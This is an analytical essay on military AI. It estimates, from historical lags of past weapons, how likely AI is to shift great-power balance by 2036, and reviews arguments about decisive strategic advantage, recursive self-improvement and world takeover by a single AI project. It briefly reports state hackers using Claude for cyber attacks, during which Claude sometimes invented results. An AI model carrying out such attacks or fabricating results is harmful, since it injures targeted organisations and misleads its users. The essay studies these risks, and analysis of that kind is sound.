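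CSET applied Krepinevich's four elements of a military revolution and found rapid but uneven technological change, some new systems, and very little operational innovation or organisational adaptation. It did so before the war with Iran, and given Maven's growth since then, it seems to have underestimated the new systems. Its finding on operational innovation has held up better, because American forces still use AI mainly to connect sensors to weapons faster, which CSET says has been their goal since the Gulf War.

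Cyber operations come closest to one great power using AI against another. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty companies and government agencies around the world. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, but it sometimes invented results, and only a few of the attacks succeeded. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a group linked to Iran had tried to use Claude to target American naval forces, according to CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military*. Such operations may have given a state useful information, but no government is known to have won or lost anything decisive because of them.

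| | Bought or built | Used in war | Decisive effect on a peer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven, United States | over 100,000 users | Ukraine from 2022, Iran 2026 | none |
| Language models, United States | in classified work since 2024 | Iran 2026 | none |
| Targeting software, Israel | yes | Gaza from 2023 | none |
| AI on drones, Ukraine | yes | against Russia | share of the credit unknown |
| Chinese army programmes | prototypes and research | none known | none |
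| Cyber operations | yes | mostly spying in peacetime | none known |

The use of AI in war now resembles the use of aircraft in 1918, when armies flew them in very large numbers but mostly to find targets for other weapons. In 2018 Horowitz wrote in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* that the use of AI in war was not yet comparable even to the first use of the tank.

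### The chance of a decisive effect in the next ten years

Past lags can give a rough probability that AI will have a decisive effect by 2036. The figures below are simple arithmetic on the seven lags, not a published forecast. The calculation first removes every technology whose lag was shorter than the time AI has already been waiting. It then counts how many of the remaining lags ended within the following ten years:

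share = lags that end in the next ten years ⁄ lags longer than the time already passed

If military AI started in 2012, 14 years have passed. This comparison excludes nuclear weapons, which had their decisive effect only 10 years after the first device, and leaves six technologies. AI will reach year 24 in 2036. Of the six technologies, only the submarine, at 17 years, had its decisive effect between years 14 and 24, which is one in six, or 17 percent.

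If AI started in 2011 instead, it would have had 25 years by 2036. The tank took exactly 25 years to change the balance, so the share of technologies that did so within that time rises from one in six to two in six.

| Start | Years passed | Longer lags | Ending in the next ten years | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI research, 1956 | 70 | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| Traffic signs, 2011 | 15 | 6 | 2 | 33% |
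| Deep learning, 2012 | 14 | 6 | 1 | 17% |
| Project Maven, 2017 (programme lags) | 9 | 6 | 1 | 17% |
| Language models, 2022 | 4 | 7 | 1 | 14% |
| Future system | 0 | 7 | 1 | 14%, from the year it arrives |

The last two rows depend entirely on nuclear weapons. If their decisive effect came with Japan's surrender in 1945, both shares drop to nothing.

The jump between 2011 and 2012 comes from the small number of cases. The one-year gap between a traffic-sign contest and a photograph contest is not a good reason to double an estimate of AI's military effect. With six cases, the share can only move in steps of 17 percentage points, and changing any date by one year can cause a step. The tank's lag, for example, could reasonably be anything from 23 to 28 years. Even if the six cases were independent random draws, a result of one in six would give a 95 percent confidence interval for the true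 chance of under 1 percent to about 64 percent.

Assuming the same chance of a decisive effect every year avoids the steps. The waits for the seven technologies, measured from their device dates, total about 320 years, counting the two unfinished cases up to 2026. Five decisive effects occurred in that time, or one for every 64 years. At that rate, the probability of a decisive effect within ten years would be 1 − (63 ⁄ 64)¹⁰, or about 15 percent, whatever the starting date. This estimate is not necessarily more accurate, since the chance surely varies from year to year, and leaving out precision strike and drones would raise the result to about a third.

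Counting failed weapons has the opposite effect. Adding one failure for each of the five successes, in line with Hundley's guess, lowers the share with a 2012 start from one in six to one in eleven. Extending the horizon to 2049 makes more difference than any of these adjustments, because four of the six remaining lags would have ended by then.

The method is useful for showing that history alone gives little support for certainty that AI will, or will not, change the balance between great powers by 2036. It cannot distinguish a 10 percent probability of that change from a 30 percent one.

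### Single weapons, nuclear weapons or electricity

All these shares assume that AI belongs in the same class as the seven technologies. The table shows when AI would have its decisive effect if it repeated the lag of each of three reference classes. The lag for single weapons is 25 to 39 years, the range of the median under different dates and definitions. Individual weapons varied more, and the submarine took only 17 years. The lag for electricity is 28 to 79 years, counted from the dynamo or the transformer.

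| Reference class | Lag | From 1956 | From 2012 | From 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single weapons (median) | 25–39 | 1981–1995 | 2037–2051 | 2047–2061 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 1966 | 2022 | 2032 |
| Electricity | 28–79 | 1984–2035 | 2040–2091 | 2050–2101 |

Three of these dates have already passed without AI decisively changing the balance between great powers. Counting from 1956, AI has already taken longer than any single weapon that succeeded, and even counting from 2012, it has taken longer than nuclear weapons.

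AI and nuclear weapons are comparable in that both might transform strategy and dramatically change the balance of power, but Ding and Dafoe argue that nuclear fission had few military uses, whereas AI has a great many, most of which nobody can foresee. They expect improvements in communications, intelligence and logistics to matter more together than any AI weapon. Maven's spread into logistics and budgeting fits that expectation fairly well. The nuclear comparison would suit a future AI system better if it gave one state a single overwhelming capability that its rivals lacked. Even then, the decisive effect might take years, as it did after the first atomic bomb.

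A single use of AI, such as steering a drone or choosing targets, is best compared to a single weapon. Of the three, electricity is the closest comparison for AI as a whole. Horowitz agrees with Ding and Dafoe that AI is an enabling technology, more like electricity or the combustion engine than a weapon, but he thinks it could spread between armed forces faster than they expect.

Even if military AI spreads as slowly as electricity did, one application could become decisive well before late in the century, while most units are still learning to use the others. The last years in the table reflect widespread adoption, and individual uses of electricity had large effects well before that, as radio intercepts did at Tannenberg.

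## Which causes of delay advanced AI could remove

People did nearly all the work that made past lags long, from designing engines to training crews. AI could take over some of that work, including improving AI itself, and this is the best reason to doubt that the historical lags apply to AI. An armed force can also copy new software to every unit at once and update it overnight, which it could not do with tanks, and it can launch a cyber attack without building a new fleet. But it would still have to build factories, and its opponents will have AI too.

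### What a lead of two or three years could be worth

In *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Aschenbrenner (2024) argues that the first country with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best human experts, could dominate any country without it. His model is the 1991 Gulf War, in which Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and the coalition had no clear advantage in the number of troops, tanks or guns. Yet by his figures, the coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes this to the coalition's lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology.

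He expects superintelligence to create such a lead quickly, because billions of automated scientists and engineers would make a century of military progress in less than a decade. A head start of two or three years would therefore equal at least 20 to 30 years of progress at the old pace. He thinks even one year might be enough, though it would equal only a little over ten. He concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction would slow these changes.

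The analogy with the 1991 Gulf War leaves out how long the United States had to prepare. Malkasian, a historian of American warfare, attributes the outcome partly to the ground offensive, which used armour and ideas about manoeuvre that the United States had developed in the 1970s and 1980s. The coalition therefore had years to build the equipment and practise with it. If the United States had invented these weapons only in 1991, it would have had to fight with older ones.

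*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) made a similar argument five years earlier. Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, started from a colleague's prediction that the future would be "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster". He thought that at several points in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the whole world as it was 30 years earlier. His example is that the Germany of 1939 could have done this if sent back to 1910. If progress runs 10 to 100 times faster, the same 30-year lead takes between about four months and three years to build up.

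Kokotajlo explained that one AI project could get that far ahead by using everyone else's published discoveries, keeping its own secret and relying on investors' money in the meantime. He argued that spies would not become ten times more effective just because research had sped up, and that even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb. He estimated at least a 30 percent chance that a single project would be able to take over the world if it chose to.

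Kokotajlo's argument has two weaknesses. The Germany of 1939 would have arrived in a world that produced far less oil, and its tanks and aircraft might soon have run short of fuel. He also imagines the leading project ending up six months ahead, which he equates with 15 to 150 years of progress during the Industrial Revolution. At the speeds he starts from, six months would equal five to 50 years, and the low end of that range is well short of the 30 years he thinks necessary.

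He later found a larger mistake himself, which was to confuse a lead measured in discoveries with a lead measured in time. Suppose one project is three years ahead of another, and both get most of their new ideas from published research. If that research speeds up tenfold, the second project reaches the first one's present position in about four months. The leader has as many secrets as before, but they keep it ahead for much less time. Keeping a three-year lead at that speed would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years in the twentieth century.

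Kokotajlo withdrew his reason for expecting a short lead to last, but not his claim that one could be decisive. He still thought that a company doing about 30 percent of the important research itself could probably get far enough ahead. Nobody seems to be that far ahead now. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) write in *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, that only a few countries produce the most advanced models but that many groups are not far behind.

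### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect a more gradual change. In slides based on their joint paper, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan separates the invention of a model from the products that use it, their early adoption, and the slower adaptation of people and organisations. A language model is an invention, for example, and a code editor built on it is a product. He sees a big gap between the two, because tests of a model do not show whether a product will be useful. A later article from the Knight First Amendment Institute restates the pair's argument that many "speed limits" delay the economic effect of a new capability, since companies have to build products, change how their staff work and deal with regulation.

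*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, disputes both that advanced AI will spread slowly and that progress has strict speed limits. The dispute is mostly about civilian life, and Narayanan and Kapoor's paper leaves out military AI. An army at war can ignore many of the rules that slow a hospital or a bank. In peacetime it may be slower than either. The Pentagon, for example, was slow to give Maven long-term funding.

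Ding and Dafoe expect something similar, based on the history of electricity. They think strategists often mistake rapid progress in a technology for rapid adoption by armed forces. They also mention evidence that recent general-purpose technologies have taken less time to raise productivity than earlier ones. They project that AI's gestation could last until the 2050s, but if that trend continues, it will end sooner.

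### Research and engineering

The case for much faster change depends heavily on using AI to do AI research, because better AI could speed up every later project. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the end point as recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. The company writes that this has not happened and is not inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

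Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's products and systems in May 2026, up from low single digits in February 2025 (The Next Web, *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, 2026). Its engineers now ship about eight times as much code per quarter as they did before 2025, according to Fortune (2026). In September, Anthropic said that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to estimate these research and development shares, so they deserve some caution.

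Even so, Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. An eightfold increase in code is consistent with this, because researchers also spend time choosing what to try, waiting for computers to run the experiments and judging the results. Suppose that writing code took half of the time in a research project and now takes an eighth as long. The project then takes 0.5 + 0.5 ⁄ 8, or about 56 percent of the original time, so it runs less than twice as fast. A good deal of the extra code may also be unnecessary.

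*RSI Is the New AGI* collects similar doubts from outside the company. In it, Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, points to shortages of data and computing power. Others stress how far an AI system that carries out an engineer's requests is from one that runs the whole research effort. OpenAI, however, says it sees early signs of self-improvement in its current systems. Companies or governments could also choose to hold research back. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes Anthropic as wanting the world to have the option of slowing or pausing the most advanced work.

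The gap between effort and result is wider in engineering. A study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 percent but releases of finished software by only 30 percent, and downloads did not rise to match. The study covers ordinary software, and a missile or submarine has many more parts to build and fit together.

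There is little evidence from the other sciences. Microsoft's chief executive aims to fit the next 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials into 25. Pruet and colleagues contrast this aim with Kapoor and Narayanan's warning that AI might make such good predictions from a wrong theory that scientists keep the theory for longer. Pruet and colleagues think the case that AI will substantially advance science is getting stronger, but they found very few measurements of its effect. A tenfold increase in the speed of military research is therefore still an assumption, and the best-documented laboratory has not sustained even a twofold increase.

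### Testing

AI can run thousands of simulated trials in the time an army needs to prepare one real exercise. There is some precedent for learning this way, since the war games at Newport taught the US Navy a great deal about carriers before it had good ones. Pruet and colleagues are even more hopeful. They conclude from the past decade that deep learning will solve any problem for which people can measure success, given enough data and computing power.

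Success in a war between great powers is very hard to measure, because such wars are rare and each side hides its best equipment. A simulation also includes only the countermeasures its designers thought of. Even a thousand simulated firings of the Excalibur shell would have overestimated its accuracy if they left out the Russian jamming that reportedly ruined it in Ukraine. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale's 2025 essay on how AI might let one actor dominate the rest, adds that a new kind of weapon may need slow and costly physical experiments and may still fail outside the laboratory.

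Ukraine has the best data on modern combat, including videos of drone strikes. An AI developer could learn much from these videos about finding Russian vehicles among trees, but far less about ships, aircraft or a war over long distances in the Pacific.

Testing in the past was poor partly because data was short, and partly because militaries sometimes saw no need to test. AI would have analysed the photographs behind the Butt Report faster, but the RAF first had to see a reason to check its crews' claims.

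### Production

Software needs almost no production. Once a program can recognise a tank or plan a supply route, an army can install it everywhere for little more than the cost of the computers. Pruet and colleagues estimate that the United States has more than five million specialised AI chips, so a chip shortage is unlikely to delay the use of AI in most American office work. But a drone or missile that works without a radio link must carry its own chip.

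Cyber operations require almost no manufacturing, and they are the most likely way for a new AI system to affect a rival great power within months. The evidence so far is modest, since few of the attacks that Anthropic disclosed in 2025 succeeded. Attacks using better models would presumably succeed more often. But a defender whose systems are easy to update can copy a fix as easily as an attacker can copy an attack.

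Aschenbrenner's argument about physical weapons depends on robots. If they could do all factory work, he thinks the economy might grow by tens of percent a year, and the leading country could build millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. But at 30 percent a year, output slightly more than doubles in three years and takes almost nine to grow tenfold. A lead of two or three years would therefore have to become decisive mainly through software or small numbers of much better weapons.

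Pruet and colleagues give an example of how far research could outpace production. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles. If AI made research on undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030, the science would reach by 2040 the point it would otherwise have reached by 2130, and the last of the twelve submarines would not yet have gone on its first deployment. They conclude that present planning cannot cope with that pace. But a rival that wanted to find those submarines would also have to manufacture its new sensors, place them across an ocean and keep them working. If it bought sensors as slowly as the United States buys submarines, the better science would be of little use to it for years.

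Cheap weapons avoid much of this delay. Ukraine makes millions of drones a year from imported parts in ordinary workshops, without robot-run factories. Production can evidently speed up greatly, even without AI, when the weapon is simple and the need is desperate.

### Training and doctrine

A human pilot takes months to train, and the skill is lost when the pilot dies. Once a program learns to fly a drone, every copy of it has the skill. AI can also reduce the number of people who need training, as Maven reportedly has for targeting.

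Most military machines still need skilled people around them. *Technological Evolution on the Battlefield*, published by the American think tank CSIS, reports that Russia and Ukraine have both stepped up recruitment and training for drone units, which need very different skills from traditional infantry. Ukrainian operators, for example, have to learn about aviation weather. Ding and Dafoe expect armed forces to need star researchers less than a broad supply of AI engineers who can adapt general models to particular military tasks. AI may help meet that need, since it already writes and adapts software well.

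Doctrine is harder to speed up. AI could play far more war games than the officers at Newport did, and it might find ideas they would have missed. Pruet and colleagues suggest that a system able to plan further ahead than its opponent could set traps by offering moves that look attractive until several steps later. A small improvement in planning could then bring a sudden advantage, once the system can plan slightly further ahead than its opponent. This works best when both sides' positions are known, as in chess, but commanders in a war often do not know where their own units are.

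An armed force also has to accept the new ideas. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on how well the military absorbs it, and compared the problem to a feast set before someone whose jaw is wired shut. Another expert they interviewed thought that officials had enough information about AI but did not yet believe in it. If Rosen is right, such belief spreads in peacetime only as younger officers rise to command. An AI planner would not have to be promoted, but a senior officer would still have to be willing to act on its plans.

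The war with Iran in 2026 is the best recent evidence on this stage. American forces used Maven mostly to do a familiar job faster, without new doctrine, roughly as the British used tanks at Cambrai.

War can shorten this stage even without AI. The Red Army recovered well enough to encircle the Germans at Stalingrad about 17 months after the invasion began. Few armies learn that fast in peacetime, and the Soviet Union suffered millions of casualties while its army learned.

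### The opponent's response

Opponents lengthen the delay by finding ways to make a new weapon less effective, which forces its owner to improve it. A country with much better AI might adapt so fast that its rival never catches up, or win before the rival can respond, as Germany did against France in 1940.

But a peer would probably have AI too, and could use it to design countermeasures. Russia and Ukraine have already gone through several rounds of adapting their drones and jammers to counter each other's. If AI halved the length of each round for both sides, each new weapon would lose its effect sooner, so faster innovation would not necessarily bring a decisive effect any closer.

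A rival could also try to stop the leader before its advantage matured. Pruet and colleagues argue that if AI's benefits grow gradually, the country behind has little reason to attack, since it can live with a moderate disadvantage. But if a small lead could suddenly become overwhelming, attacking early looks much more attractive. Pimpale notes that AI development is now quite vulnerable to cyber and physical attacks. So the sudden advance Aschenbrenner expects is the kind most likely to provoke sabotage, at least if rivals believe it is coming.

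Nuclear weapons make any attempt at domination more dangerous, but Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would overcome even them. He expects better sensors to find submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones to sabotage missiles on the ground, and huge numbers of interceptors to shoot down the rest. According to Pimpale, deterrence fails only if the victim's leaders cannot or will not order retaliation, if too few of their weapons survive, or if the retaliation does too little harm to matter.

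The attacker would need to be almost perfect. If it had an independent 95 percent chance of destroying each of ten missile submarines at sea, its chance of destroying all ten would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. At 99 percent for each submarine, it would be about 90 percent, which leaves a one-in-ten chance that at least one survives with enough warheads to destroy many cities. The attacker could not rehearse against the real submarines without risking discovery, so it would have to trust its estimates. The sensors are also far from ready. Pruet and colleagues report that AI shows promise in the search for superconductors, which could make magnetic detectors sensitive enough to find submarines and practical to use at sea, but nobody has confirmed a breakthrough.

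Nuclear forces that can survive an attack are a good reason to doubt that a short lead in AI would bring complete dominance, but a weaker reason to doubt that AI will change the balance at all. A state could use AI to close a stretch of sea to a rival's fleet, or to keep its own networks running while the rival's failed, without threatening the rival's nuclear-armed submarines. The rival might well give way over an island or a shipping route rather than start a nuclear war.

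### From 25 years to five

A simple calculation shows how much each stage matters. Take a lag of 25 years, which was the tank's, and assume that research and engineering account for 30 percent of it. If AI makes part of the work faster, the new lag is:

new lag = old lag × (1 − p + p ⁄ s)

Here p is the share of the lag that speeds up, and s is how many times faster that share becomes. The formula is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to calculate how much a program gains when one part of it runs faster. If p is 0.3 and s is 10, a 25-year lag falls to 25 × (0.7 + 0.03), or about 18 years. Even if research and engineering took no time at all, 17.5 years would remain.

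Working out what a five-year lag would require also means dividing up the other 17.5 years. The table allots 3 years to testing, 4 to production, 3 to training, 5 to doctrine and 2.5 to dealing with the opponent's response. These are round numbers for illustration, not measurements.

| Stages that run ten times faster | Lag in years |
|---|---|
| None | 25 |
| Research and engineering | 18.25 |
| Also testing and production | 11.95 |
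| Also training and doctrine | 4.75 |
| Also the opponent's response | 2.5 |

On these assumptions, the lag falls below five years only if testing, production, training and doctrine also run about ten times faster. If every stage after engineering sped up equally, including the opponent's response, each would have to run about four times faster. If doctrine still developed at its old speed, the lag could not fall below five years, because doctrine alone would take that long.

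The assumption most open to challenge is that research and engineering took only 30 percent of the tank's 25-year lag, since much of that time went into making a faster and more reliable machine. If the share were 70 percent, doing this work ten times faster would cut the lag to about nine years. The share would have to be 89 percent for the same speed-up alone to cut the lag to five years. The aeroplane, which waited decades for better engines, comes closer to that share than the tank does. The tenfold speed-up is just as uncertain. If research and engineering only doubled in speed, a 30 percent share would give a lag of about 21 years.

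The stages also overlap in practice, whereas adding them together assumes that each began when the last one ended. The US Navy worked out carrier tactics while it waited for better aircraft, so if the aircraft had arrived five years earlier, the tactics might not have been ready. When stages overlap, speeding up only one of them usually saves less time than the formula predicts.

The formula also doesn't account for peace. Most of the 25 years the tank took to change the balance fell between the two world wars, and faster research would not have made the second one start sooner. AI could change the balance without a war if a government gave up an important aim because of what a rival's AI might do, as the great powers did with nuclear weapons. The rival would first have to make its threat believable, probably by showing some of what its systems could do, which would give others a chance to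 copy them.

If the count starts with the release of ChatGPT in 2022, a 25-year lag would end in 2047, an 18-year lag in 2040 and a five-year lag in 2027. A 2027 date would require the slower stages to be moving already several times faster than they did for the tank. Drone production in Ukraine is probably moving that fast, but there is little sign that doctrine or the testing of AI against a peer adversary is.
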